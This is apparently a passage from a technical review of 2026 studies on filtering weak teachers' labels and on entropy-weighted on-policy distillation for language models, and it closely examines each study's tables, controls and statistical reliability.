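In the preference experiments, GPT-4o compared each student's answers with the answers that student gave before training. On harmlessness, it preferred the trained student's answers 64.0% of the time with RAVEN and 62.7% with equal weights. With 1,000 test examples, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. RAVEN also needed a modified preference loss here, which may account for part of its lead.

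### Learning to recognise the teacher's errors

Giving each teacher a single weight doesn't help when there is only one teacher, so *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) filters individual labels, using true labels from another benchmark to learn which of the teacher's answers to trust. Its neural trust function uses the teacher's activations at the last token of an answer to predict whether the answer is correct.

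For world-knowledge questions, the predictor was trained on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and then used to score the teacher's answers on five other benchmarks. The student was trained on the highest-scoring answers. For mathematics, the predictor was trained on simple word problems and used to filter answers to harder problems.

Their measure, recovery, starts from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning, whereas PGR starts from the teacher's accuracy. For OLMo2-13B, the teacher scored 43.1% and the student scored 73.8% before fine-tuning. The student scored 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. The recovery is only 12%, but the PGR would be 83%, mostly because the student was already far better than its teacher. Recovery is therefore the better measure of what the labels contributed.

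The table gives accuracy in percent, with recovery in brackets.

| Training | OLMo2-13B, world knowledge | Qwen3-14B, world knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 79.4 | 45.8 |
| Unfiltered labels | 74.7 (12.2) | 86.0 (86.8) | 43.0 (−47.0) |
| Labels filtered by confidence | 75.1 (17.6) | 85.7 (82.9) | 41.3 (−74.5) |
| Labels filtered by the predictor | 80.9 (95.9) | 87.1 (101.3) | 51.1 (92.2) |
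| True labels | 81.2 | 87.0 | 51.7 |

For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, filtering by the teacher's confidence was worse than not filtering. The differences are too small to prove that the filter did harm (for Llama, about eight problems out of 500). But filtering by confidence clearly failed to select the labels worth keeping, while filtering with the predictor selected them for both models.

The OLMo2-13B result depends heavily on one benchmark, OpenBookQA. Unfiltered labels lowered the student's accuracy there from 65.4% to 54.2%, while the predictor's labels raised it to 78.8%. On the other four benchmarks together, unfiltered labels recovered 70%, confidence-filtered labels 73% and the predictor's labels 99%.

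### A possible overlap in the training data

The predictor's accuracy on the world-knowledge benchmarks looks too good. For answers from OLMo2-1B, the teacher of OLMo2-13B, its AUCs were:

| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | SciQ | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.996 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.689 |

OLMo2-1B answered only a third of the OpenBookQA test questions correctly, so it would be surprising if its activations revealed almost perfectly which of its answers were right. The predictor may already have been trained on the questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report about 100,000 training examples for MMLU. MMLU has only about 16,000 exam questions of its own, but it comes with an auxiliary training set of about 100,000, which includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If they used that set, the predictor was trained on the true answers to many of the questions it later filtered.

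This would also explain why the predictor seemed to work better on new benchmarks than on those it was trained on. With the Qwen teacher, its average AUC was 0.92 when it was trained on MMLU and tested on the five benchmarks, and 0.82 when it was trained and tested on the same benchmark. They attribute the difference to MMLU's larger size.

SciQ and SocialIQA are probably a fairer test. On those two, OLMo2-13B averaged 78.9% with unfiltered labels, 79.3% with confidence filtering, 80.3% with the predictor and 80.5% with true labels. The predictor was still the best filter, but it beat confidence filtering by one point instead of nearly six. The predictor's success in mathematics doesn't depend on MMLU.

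Changing the task format hurt the predictor far more than changing the benchmark did. A predictor trained on chess puzzles and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Its calibration error was still only 0.034, so checking calibration alone would have missed the failure. The predictor also needs many labels. In chess, its AUC rose from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

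### Cleaner labels or better examples

A filter changes which examples the student sees as well as how many of their labels are right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues separated these effects in chess, where the predictor trained and worked on puzzles from the same collection. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B, whose teacher was the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B:

| Training puzzles | Moves to learn | Accuracy |
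|---|---|---|
| Random | Teacher's | 38.1 |
| Random, with the same mix of difficulty as the predictor's choice | Teacher's | 35.9 |
| Chosen by the predictor | Teacher's | 44.1 |
| Chosen by the predictor | True | 43.6 |
| Standard true-label training | True | 39.9 |

About 95% of the labels the predictor kept were correct. Replacing the teacher's moves with the true ones changed little, and both students trained on these puzzles beat the one trained the standard way on true labels. The choice of puzzles must therefore explain most of the difference. Their lower average difficulty can't be the whole reason, because a random selection with the same mix of difficulties did worst.

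A recovery above 100% therefore doesn't mean that the teacher's labels were better than true ones. Someone with true labels could also choose the examples more carefully, and the fairest ceiling would be the performance of a student trained that way.

### What a discarded example costs

With no true labels to fall back on, a filter has to remove enough errors to make up for the examples it throws away.

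The comparisons in *Trust Functions* leave out most of this loss of training data. For world knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave every method as many examples as the teacher had labelled correctly, up to 2,000. Counting these required the target benchmark's true labels. The unfiltered student trained on a random sample of that size, although it could have used every label the teacher produced, which on OpenBookQA would have been roughly three times as many. Burns and colleagues compared training on a small, confidence-filtered part of the data with training on all of it, which may be one reason they found so little benefit from filtering.

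In a similar test from RAVEN's ablations, students trained only on images where all three teachers agreed had a PGR of 11.1%, compared with 10.4% for students trained on every image with equal weights. Using agreement as a filter is a simple hard gate, and here the cleaner labels barely made up for the lost images.

If nobody knows how many of the teacher's labels are right, someone has to choose a cut-off. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest doing this with a small labelled sample from the new data. Among the $n$ sample labels that pass a given cut-off, let $\hat r$ be the share that are wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate is no higher than

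$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

They choose the lowest cut-off that keeps this bound under a target. With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, a target of 10% and $\delta=0.1$, the rule kept 16% of the teacher's labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. However, the bound holds only for a cut-off fixed in advance, and the rule tries many. After a correction for this, the lowest bound was 15%, so no cut-off met the target.

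The discarded examples also tend to be harder than the rest. On a set of 2,749 competition mathematics problems, the easiest group made up 12% of the problems but 57% of those the predictor selected for the weakest teacher. The predictor kept 14 of the 890 problems in the hardest group. A student trained on this selection has to learn to solve hard problems almost entirely from easy ones. This can work if easy and hard problems have enough in common, as the theorem about neighbouring inputs requires, but it is less likely to work when a shift makes the teacher unreliable on a whole kind of problem.

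Choosing between teachers avoids this loss because every example stays in training. But RAVEN, like the forecasting router described earlier, can't reduce its teachers' combined influence when all of them are wrong. On photographs distorted by frost or glass blur, its students still did worse than their teachers.

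## Measurements of language-model teachers on text the student wrote

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text the student wrote, including its mistakes. Each token builds on the ones before it, so a long attempt can drift far from anything in the teacher's training. An entropy gate can protect the student from unreliable scores on such text only if the teacher's entropy rises as the text drifts.

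### The completion test

One way to test a teacher on student text is to cut the student's attempt short, let the teacher finish it, and check the final answer. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *O2PD* on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Working alone, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part got longer. When the student finished the teacher's attempts instead, its accuracy rose with the length of the teacher's part.

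Zu and colleagues conclude that the teacher's guidance is less reliable later in an attempt. But the curves would move in these directions even if the teacher had no trouble with unfamiliar text. If the student writes the whole attempt, the teacher has nothing left to add, so the score must be the student's own 73.8%. The test can still show how quickly the teacher's advantage shrinks.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on five sets of harder competition problems. One teacher, Qwen3-4B, finished attempts by Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size without the later reasoning training. The other, a 7B DeepSeek model, finished attempts by a 1.5B one. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

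| Share of the attempt already written | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 61.0 | 32.8 | 28.9 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Its student | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B teacher | 46.6 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Its student | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

The students' rows are constant because a student that finishes its own attempt has made an ordinary attempt, wherever the text is cut. Qwen3-4B lost 58% of its lead over that baseline in the first quarter of the text, much faster than the test requires. The DeepSeek teacher lost 37% of its lead in the same quarter.

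Zhang and colleagues note that they didn't test the teachers on prefixes the teachers had written themselves, so the length of the text might explain the fall in scores. Their argument about the students answers this concern, because a teacher that finishes its own text should also score the same at every length, given the same sampling settings and enough room to finish. It is harder to tell whether the teachers do worse because the student's style is unfamiliar or because its text contains errors, since Qwen3-4B-Base gets about seven in eight of these problems wrong.

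Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, measured how a 32B teacher's accuracy falls as it finishes longer partial attempts by a 1.5B student at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On their fitted curve, the teacher's accuracy is about 67% after 2,000 tokens of student text and 48% after 14,000. After the student was trained with on-policy distillation, the figures were 66% and 31%. They conclude that training makes the teacher unreliable sooner. The steeper drop could also arise because the trained student finishes easy problems quickly, so that the attempts still running at 14,000 tokens are mostly at hard ones.

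Completion accuracy is also an imperfect guide to what a student can learn, because distillation uses the teacher's next-token probabilities, not its finished solutions. At the 90% mark, the two teachers in the table scored 9.9 and 6.9 points higher than their students, but ordinary on-policy distillation raised the first student's score by 19.0 points and the second's by only 0.6. The first student ended at 31.5%, higher than its teacher had scored when finishing half-written attempts. A teacher's next-token probabilities can evidently be useful even on attempts that the teacher would fail to complete correctly.

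### Attempts that have already gone wrong

In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same model as student and teacher, but gave the teacher a reference solution. They sorted the student's attempts by whether the final answer was right. As the student's prefix grew, the teacher's completion accuracy dropped markedly on wrong attempts but held steady or improved on right ones.

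Sorting attempts by outcome guarantees some of this gap, since a complete wrong attempt scores 0% and a complete right one scores 100%. Having the student finish the same prefixes again, without the reference solution, would show how much the teacher adds. The drop is still a reason to look at wrong attempts separately, because an average over all attempts hides it.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, call the underlying problem prefix failure, meaning that the student's text contains an error and no continuation can reach the right answer without retracting part of it. They argue that the teacher's next-token distribution then has two modes. One is on tokens that continue the faulty argument, because that is what usually follows such text. The other is on tokens that begin a correction, such as "Wait" or "Actually".

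An entropy gate's response would depend on how the teacher divides probability between the two modes. The entropy is only 0.20 nats whether the teacher gives 95% to continuing or 95% to turning back, so the gate stays open in both cases. This is right when the teacher favors turning back, but when it favors continuing, the student is trained to continue the error. At an even split, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the gate starts to close, although the teacher gives half its probability to a correction that the student would hardly ever make by itself. Jiang and colleagues argue for the two modes from theory, so how often each split occurs is unknown.

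The direction of the KL divergence matters here too. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive how each direction changes the student's raw score for a token. With $p$ for the teacher's probability and $q$ for the student's, the push is

$$\text{forward: }p-q,\qquad \text{reverse: }q\Big[\log\frac{p}{q}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big].$$

If the teacher is evenly split on whether to turn back and the student gives turning back a 1% probability, the push towards turning back is 0.49 under forward KL but only about 0.05 under reverse KL. This is because reverse KL multiplies the push by the student's probability. A gate that halved the teacher's weight would further weaken a correction that is already small under reverse KL.

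Jiang and colleagues also argue that even a perfect teacher can only show the student how to begin a correction, because training uses text the student wrote. The teacher can recommend "Wait" at the point of the error, but the next position follows what the student wrote instead, so the teacher can only recommend "Wait" again. Changing the weights on these tokens doesn't help, since the tokens that would complete the correction aren't in the text. Jiang and colleagues concede that learning to say "Wait" may be enough to start a correction the student can finish alone.

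### Where the teacher's entropy rises and where it may not

Liu and colleagues found that the teacher's top-token probability and completion accuracy both fell further into the student's text. The top-token probability stayed higher on the teacher's own text. Entropy usually rises when the top probability falls, so an entropy gate should detect this kind of drift.

They argue that when the teacher's distribution is nearly uniform, the student is left to reinforce its own habits. But KL divergence in either direction is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so such a teacher would push the student towards nearly uniform predictions. Giving the teacher less weight in such cases seems sensible, unless its distribution is spread out because several continuations are good.

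The damage from high-entropy text seems to vary with the task. When Liu and colleagues trained a student with forward KL on long attempts at mathematical problems, its entropy rose sharply after about 50 training steps and its score fell towards zero. On a short arithmetic task, Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained with forward KL also went through a phase of writing largely incoherent, high-entropy text, but recovered and ended above 80% accuracy. A gate that blocked the teacher's signal during that phase might have prevented the recovery.

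The evidence that entropy rises on wrong attempts is weaker. Wang and colleagues averaged the teacher's entropy over all tokens up to each position, because they considered single-token values too erratic. The averages for right and wrong attempts were nearly equal at first, but later the average was higher for wrong attempts. This is a comparison between groups, and they don't report how well entropy identifies an individual wrong attempt. A running average also reacts slowly. If the entropy doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 after 500 tokens, the average would be only 0.23 a hundred tokens later. A teacher that can see the solution may also be more certain on faulty text than an ordinary teacher.

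Repetitive text causes the opposite failure. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a student stuck in a loop while the teacher gives high probability to each repeated token. The teacher is right that the pattern will probably continue, but the student is rewarded for worthless text. The paper doesn't report the teacher's entropy, but it is presumably low in a loop, in which case a gate would give these tokens full weight. The paper also found that the gaps between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities became more extreme late in attempts. Such gaps don't show that the teacher is uncertain, since a very confident teacher can produce the largest ones.

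Liu and colleagues rewarded students for choosing tokens that made the teacher more confident about the next token. A moderate reward improved the students' average scores by 1.6 and 2.6 points. With ten times the reward, a student learned to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence, and its score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 46.7% to 37.1%.

### Stopping early

Several remedies do not take the teacher's uncertainty into account. The table compares three of them with plain on-policy distillation. The scores are average percentages on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

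| Remedy and study | Teacher → student | Before training | Plain | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early, Zu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| | JustRL-1.5B → DeepSeek 1.5B | 30.9 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B with extra training → Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| Rewriting, Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4 | 25.3 | 26.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-4B | 33.3 | 35.8 | 37.9 |
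| Training the teacher, Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.5 | 31.5 | 35.3 |
| | DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.6 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| | JustRL-1.5B → DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.6 | 42.0 | 42.8 |

The simplest remedy is to end each attempt after a fixed number of tokens. In the comparison by Zu and colleagues, this changed the average by between −0.6 and +1.5 points, although they describe it as an improvement in all three pairings. Liu and colleagues also varied the maximum length. Their students' average scores over three years of AIME problems were 36.4% with a limit of 3,000 tokens, 37.2% with 9,000, 37.4% with 16,000 and 35.1% with 39,000. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they suggest that the later tokens added little for the compute they used.

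Zu and colleagues' own method lets the student finish each attempt but applies the loss only to the first 20% of it. The method also changes the loss according to how many of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens are also among the student's most likely tokens. It scored 1.9 to 5.3 points higher than plain distillation. When parts of the method were removed for one teacher-student pair, changing the loss contributed more to the gain than limiting it to the first 20%.

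Training on the first 20% of the student's text worked better than training on the last 20%, which the paper attributes to more reliable teaching near the start. But the teacher and student also disagreed most there, so the student may have had more to learn. Training on the opening alone even brought the student closer to the teacher on the rest of the text.

If the teacher becomes unreliable mainly on wrong attempts, truncating every attempt discards useful supervision. Wang and colleagues therefore truncated only the wrong ones, after 100 tokens, which requires checking the final answer. They also used forward KL on right attempts and reverse KL on wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 62.6% with plain self-distillation, 61.4% with a method that shortens all attempts, and 64.9% with theirs. Their method scored lower when they truncated all attempts, truncated none, or used one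 direction of KL throughout.

Their students also lost less ability outside mathematics. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score on a coding benchmark fell from 60.3% to 49.2% with plain self-distillation, but only to 54.1% with their method.

### Letting the teacher rewrite or take over

Jiang and colleagues replace the student's faulty text with a complete correction. The student makes an attempt, the teacher writes an improved version based on it, and the student trains on the teacher's probabilities along the improved version. Plain distillation in their comparison used the same forward KL on the original attempts, so the gains of 1.6 and 2.1 points over it come from the change of text.

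They also trained students without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on whether the final answer was correct. Those students averaged 26.1% and 37.1%, better than plain distillation in both pairings and 0.8 points below rewriting. Most of rewriting's advantage over plain distillation was therefore possible without a teacher, as long as the answers could be checked.

Other methods intervene while the student is writing. Jiang and colleagues describe one in which the teacher briefly takes over when it favours a correction, and another that returns to a sound prefix and writes a new ending. They tested an older method that mixes student and teacher tokens in one text. The 4B student reached 36.5% with this method, slightly better than with plain distillation, but the 1.7B student reached 21.6%, below its score before training.

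Rewriting loses part of the benefit of student text, which is that the student trains on the prefixes it will encounter in use. Piskorz and colleagues measured this benefit by comparing students trained on their own text with students trained entirely on the teacher's. The best average accuracies were nearly the same, at 72% and 73%. Training with reverse KL depended much more on student text than training with forward KL did. On a harder version of the arithmetic task, though, students trained on their own text did 10–15% better with either direction of KL. Student text may therefore help most when the problems change after training. The answers in these experiments averaged only about 100 tokens, so the teacher had little chance to become unreliable partway through an answer.

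### Training the teacher on student text

Zhang and colleagues cut student attempts at random points and use reinforcement learning to train the teacher to reach the right answer from there. They then freeze the teacher and distil as usual on the student's text. With this training, the accuracy of their teacher, Qwen3-4B, when continuing attempts cut at the 90% mark rose from 22.4% to 47.7%, so many of the attempts it had failed to finish correctly could still be completed. It also became a better teacher, even though its accuracy on fresh problems fell from 61.0% to 54.4%.

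Extra training alone doesn't account for this. In the first two pairings, students scored 35.3% and 33.2% when their teachers were trained on student prefixes, and 32.0% and 32.4% when their teachers received the same amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems. The advantage is clear in the first pairing but small in the second, and Zhang and colleagues caution that they have no repeated runs. A second round, using prefixes from the improved student, raised the first student's score to 36.6%, but that student and its teacher had also trained for longer.

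Training the teacher in this way requires problems with checkable answers, and researchers could use the same check to reward the student directly. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare training the teacher with rewarding the student directly, so the extra work of preparing the teacher is hard to justify on their results alone.

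## Training trials that weight a language-model teacher by its uncertainty

When a language-model teacher is uncertain about the next token, researchers can reduce its influence on the student at that token, or keep its influence and change the loss. They can also ignore the uncertainty and use checked answers to decide where the teacher influences the student. Researchers tried all three approaches in 2026, mostly on problems whose final answers a program can check.

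Several of these trials build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that needs no teacher. The student writes several answers to one problem, and a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. An answer's advantage is its mark minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This method has two weaknesses that a teacher might address. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, and if every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from that problem.

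### Less weight on uncertain tokens

SRPO, Li and colleagues' self-distillation method, addresses the problem of blaming every token in a wrong answer equally. It trains the student with GRPO on right answers and with the teacher's scores on wrong ones, using rescaled entropy weights. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that sees a correct answer from the same group. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for up to ten hours on each of five benchmarks, four on science questions and one on choosing software tools. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

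| Training | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no teacher | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Teacher on all answers | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Fixed blend of GRPO and teacher | 67.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Teacher on wrong answers, equal weights | 66.5 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Teacher on wrong answers, entropy weights | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

After ten hours, the full method led GRPO by 3.4 points and the version with equal weights led by 1.6, so the entropy weights account for 1.8 points. At the earlier times they account for only 0.4 and 0.7 points. Because of the rescaling, this gain can't come from a lower average teacher weight.

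The result could still come from chance. The biology benchmark has only 50 test questions and the tool benchmark 68. Each figure is also the best score a run reached within the time limit, selected using the test questions themselves, which favours runs that fluctuate more. Li and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a control with shuffled weights. The training and test questions come from the same benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar domains.

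They attribute the growing gain to the teacher's entropy, which rises during training and makes more of its targets unreliable. But rescaled weights don't reduce the teacher's total influence when its entropy rises everywhere. That influence falls because there are fewer wrong answers. On chemistry, about 40% of answers went to the teacher at the start, and the share shrank steadily. So the weights acted on fewer tokens while the measured gain grew. Small early differences may have accumulated, or the 1.8 points may be partly luck.

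*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same entropy weights in another self-distillation method for science questions. Its student reached 70.3%, against 56.7% for GRPO, but the researchers never trained a version without the weights. They list the weighting among the settings common to all their methods, so the other self-distillation students presumably had it too, in which case it can't explain any of the lead over those students.

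Neither study measures whether this gate reduces the variety of the student's answers. Both report only average accuracy, which can stay high even when the student solves fewer different problems.

### Entropy as a limit on how the teacher assigns credit

Giving the teacher a low weight at a token is less risky when the student has something else to learn from there. *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UECR-GRPO, in which the student falls back on the verifier's reward. The teacher is a larger model, and its overall preference for an answer is added to that reward before the advantages are computed. Its preferences for individual tokens then redistribute the verifier's credit or blame within the answer, and only this second step depends on entropy.

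Each token's share of the credit is multiplied by

$$w_t=1+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,c_t\,(d_t-\bar d),\qquad c_t=\exp(-H_t/\tau_H).$$

Here $d_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and is positive where the teacher's preference calls for a larger weight. $H_t$ is the teacher's entropy, $\bar d$ is the average of $d_t$ weighted by $c_t$, and $\rho$ and $\tau_H$ are constants. The weights always average 1. Suppose a wrong answer has two tokens, and the teacher favors one ($d=-0.8$) and disfavors the other ($d=0.8$). With $\rho=0.5$ and a fully confident teacher, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, so the disfavored token is penalized more. If the teacher is uncertain about the disfavored token, with $c=0.2$, the weights become 0.93 and 1.07. As the teacher's certainty falls, the weights approach the equal weights of ordinary GRPO.

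Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a 1.7B and a 4B student on mathematics problems and tested them on five sets of competition problems. The students averaged 17.21% and 65.09% respectively, beating the best baseline by 0.89 and 0.56 points. The 4B student's lead depends on one contest, AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. The student scored 3.06 points above the baseline there and slightly below it on average across the other four sets.

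An ablation on three of the contests separates the parts of the method for the 1.7B student:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier's reward only | 17.2 |
| Reward combined with the teacher's overall preference | 20.3 |
| Plus redistributed credit, without entropy | 21.1 |
| Plus redistributed credit, with entropy | 25.6 |

The entropy factor adds 4.5 points here, the largest effect of uncertainty weighting in any of these trials. Without it, the method would have scored below the two strongest baselines, which averaged 24.7% and 24.0% on the same contests. The gain is unlikely to come just from weakening the redistribution. No redistribution gave 20.3% and full redistribution gave 21.1%, so an intermediate strength without the entropy factor would have to do far better than either to explain it.

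There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, however. AMC 2023, one of the three contests, has 40 problems with 12 answers to each, so every score must be a multiple of 1/480. The full method's score there, 52.04%, falls between two possible scores, 51.88% and 52.08%. All the ablation's AMC scores except the reward-only one also fall between possible scores. They may be averages over several checkpoints (saved versions of the student), in which case they aren't comparable with scores from a single checkpoint. The paper's appendix lists the rule for choosing checkpoints as still to be confirmed, and there are no repeated training runs.

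The measured changes in credit also look too small to matter so much. Before training, Zhang, Yang and colleagues had a language model, Opus 4.8, label the steps in wrong answers as valid or invalid. Invalid steps got 0.0048 more weight than valid ones, where the normal weight is 1. When they shuffled the teacher's entropies among the tokens of each answer, the gap averaged 0.0024, and it was smaller in all 100 shuffles than with the real entropies.

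The location of the teacher's uncertainty therefore carries information about errors, but half of the gap remained without it. The average gap is also only half a percent of a token's credit. Individual weights can move much more than the average, and the pattern may change during training, but this is weak support for a gain of 4.5 points. Training a student with shuffled entropies would have tested the effect directly. All the test problems were mathematics, like the training problems.

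### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Jin and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, strengthen the teacher's term on uncertain tokens. They want the student to learn every good continuation, whereas reverse KL tends to keep only some. Their method, Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation (EOPD), leaves the reverse KL loss on every token and adds forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8:

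$$L_t=L_t^{\text{reverse}}+\mathbf 1[H_t>0.8]\;\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t).$$

As before, $p_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $q_t$ is the student's. Computing the forward term over only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens saves memory. The forward term applies to about 15–20% of tokens once training has settled.

The extra term applies only when the teacher spreads its probability over at least three tokens, because two tokens can't produce an entropy above 0.69, which is below the threshold. If, after a prefix failure, the teacher were split evenly between one token that continues the error and one that begins a correction, the student would still learn from it through reverse KL alone.

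A toy experiment motivates the method. The teacher is a fixed distribution over 80 options, five of which have raised scores, and the student can sample only from the ten options it ranks highest. At each step the student samples an option and adjusts that option's score by the gap between the teacher's log-probability and its own. Averaged over three random seeds, the student's top choice changed about 7 times during training with a sharply peaked teacher and about 84 times with a high-entropy one. With the high-entropy teacher, the student's top ten also never settled.

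Jin and colleagues conclude that reverse KL gives unstable signals when the teacher is uncertain, but part of the instability comes from the measure. In the high-entropy case, the teacher's top choice has a probability of only about 7% and the second is nearly as likely, so small fluctuations would change the top choice of even a student that had learned these probabilities well. The experiment also has no student trained with forward KL, so it doesn't show that forward KL would be steadier.

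Evidence from real models is more direct. On AIME problems, 18.5% of the tokens the teacher generated had an entropy of at least 1.0, compared with only 6.8% for a student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation. EOPD kept the student's share much closer to the teacher's.

If the student keeps more options open, it should solve more problems when it gets several tries. Pass@8 measures this as the share of problems with at least one right answer out of eight. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the gains over ordinary on-policy distillation are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

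| Student | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.80 | 5.05 |

Pass@8 rose more than average accuracy for every student, as the argument predicts. However, the benchmarks are small, and more than half of the 4B student's gain in Pass@8 comes from solving six more problems, three on AIME 2024 and three on AMC 2023.

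### Whether the placement matters

Jin and colleagues trained several alternatives that show what the entropy threshold adds. These are averages over four of the benchmarks for the 1.7B student:

| Loss | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL only | 30.4 | 47.9 |
| Forward KL only | 30.0 | 47.3 |
| Reverse KL plus a bonus for high student entropy | 30.2 | 49.4 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL on a random 20% of tokens | 29.4 | 46.4 |
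| Reverse KL plus forward KL on every token | 30.2 | 51.1 |
| Reverse KL plus forward KL where teacher entropy exceeds 0.8 | 31.7 | 50.7 |

Applying forward KL to a random fifth of the tokens is the kind of control that the other trials lack, and it did worse than using no forward KL. This control matches the number of tokens but not the strength of the signal. It includes only a fifth of the uncertain tokens, and on the other tokens it selects, the student often agrees with the teacher already, so forward KL has little to correct. Applying forward KL to every token is a better comparison because it covers all the uncertain tokens. It did as well as the threshold method on Pass@8 and 1.5 points worse on average accuracy.

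A difference of 1.5 points may be noise. Jin and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their tests of other thresholds give an idea of how much results vary by chance. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 67.6% with a threshold of 1.0, 64.8% with 1.2, 67.6% with 1.4 and 68.1% with 1.6. Nothing in the method explains the dip at 1.2, so single runs probably differ by up to three points even on 500 problems, which is more than the gains in average accuracy.

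Pass@8 varied more regularly with the threshold. It was 86.8% and 87.6% at the two lowest thresholds, between 83.8% and 84.8% at the four higher ones, and 84.8% with reverse KL alone. The gain in Pass@8 therefore looks real, but it is uncertain whether choosing tokens by entropy works better than treating them all alike. Choosing tokens does save memory, since applying forward KL to every token used about seven times as much extra memory.

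The EOPD trial is also one of the few that test a student outside the subject it trained on. The 1.7B student trained only on mathematics problems, and EOPD raised its accuracy from 30.1% to 31.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 42.3% to 43.2% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, its win rate fell from 29.9% to 29.5%, but after a correction for length it rose from 22.9% to 23.8%. These tests concern a gap between the student's training data and its later use, but during training the teacher worked only on mathematics, which it was already good at.

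### Later tests of the method

*ReTaCo* (Ni, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested EOPD on three other pairs of models. Its own method also combines reverse KL with forward KL on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, but applies the forward term at every token position instead of using an entropy threshold. The students trained only on mathematics. The table gives their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and on three sets of questions on other subjects.

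| Student | Maths, reverse KL | Maths, EOPD | Maths, ReTaCo | Other, reverse KL | Other, EOPD | Other, ReTaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1 | 42.6 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 39.2 | 39.2 | 44.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.0 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.2 | 32.3 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 48.0 | 52.5 |

EOPD was worse than plain distillation for one student, about equal for another and clearly better for the third. ReTaCo had the highest mathematics average every time. Some scores on other subjects reflect formatting as well as knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, several students scored below the 25% expected from guessing, because an answer without a valid label counted as wrong.

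The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because Ni and colleagues ran EOPD in different software from the other two methods and with a different version of the reverse KL update. They report no repeated runs and give only average accuracy on mathematics, whereas EOPD's clearest benefit was in Pass@8.

They blame EOPD's weaker results on how it handles the tokens outside the top 16. EOPD rescales the 16 probabilities to sum to 1, which tells the student that every other token is impossible. With $P$ for the probability that the student gives the 16 tokens together, the forward loss splits into

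$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher within the 16}\,\|\,\text{student within the 16})-\log P.$$

The second part keeps pushing $P$ towards 1 even after the student has learned the right proportions. If a teacher spread its probability evenly over 80 tokens, the top 16 would have 20% of it, but the student that minimizes the combined loss would give them 58%. ReTaCo removes this push by treating all the remaining tokens as one extra option with the teacher's leftover probability.

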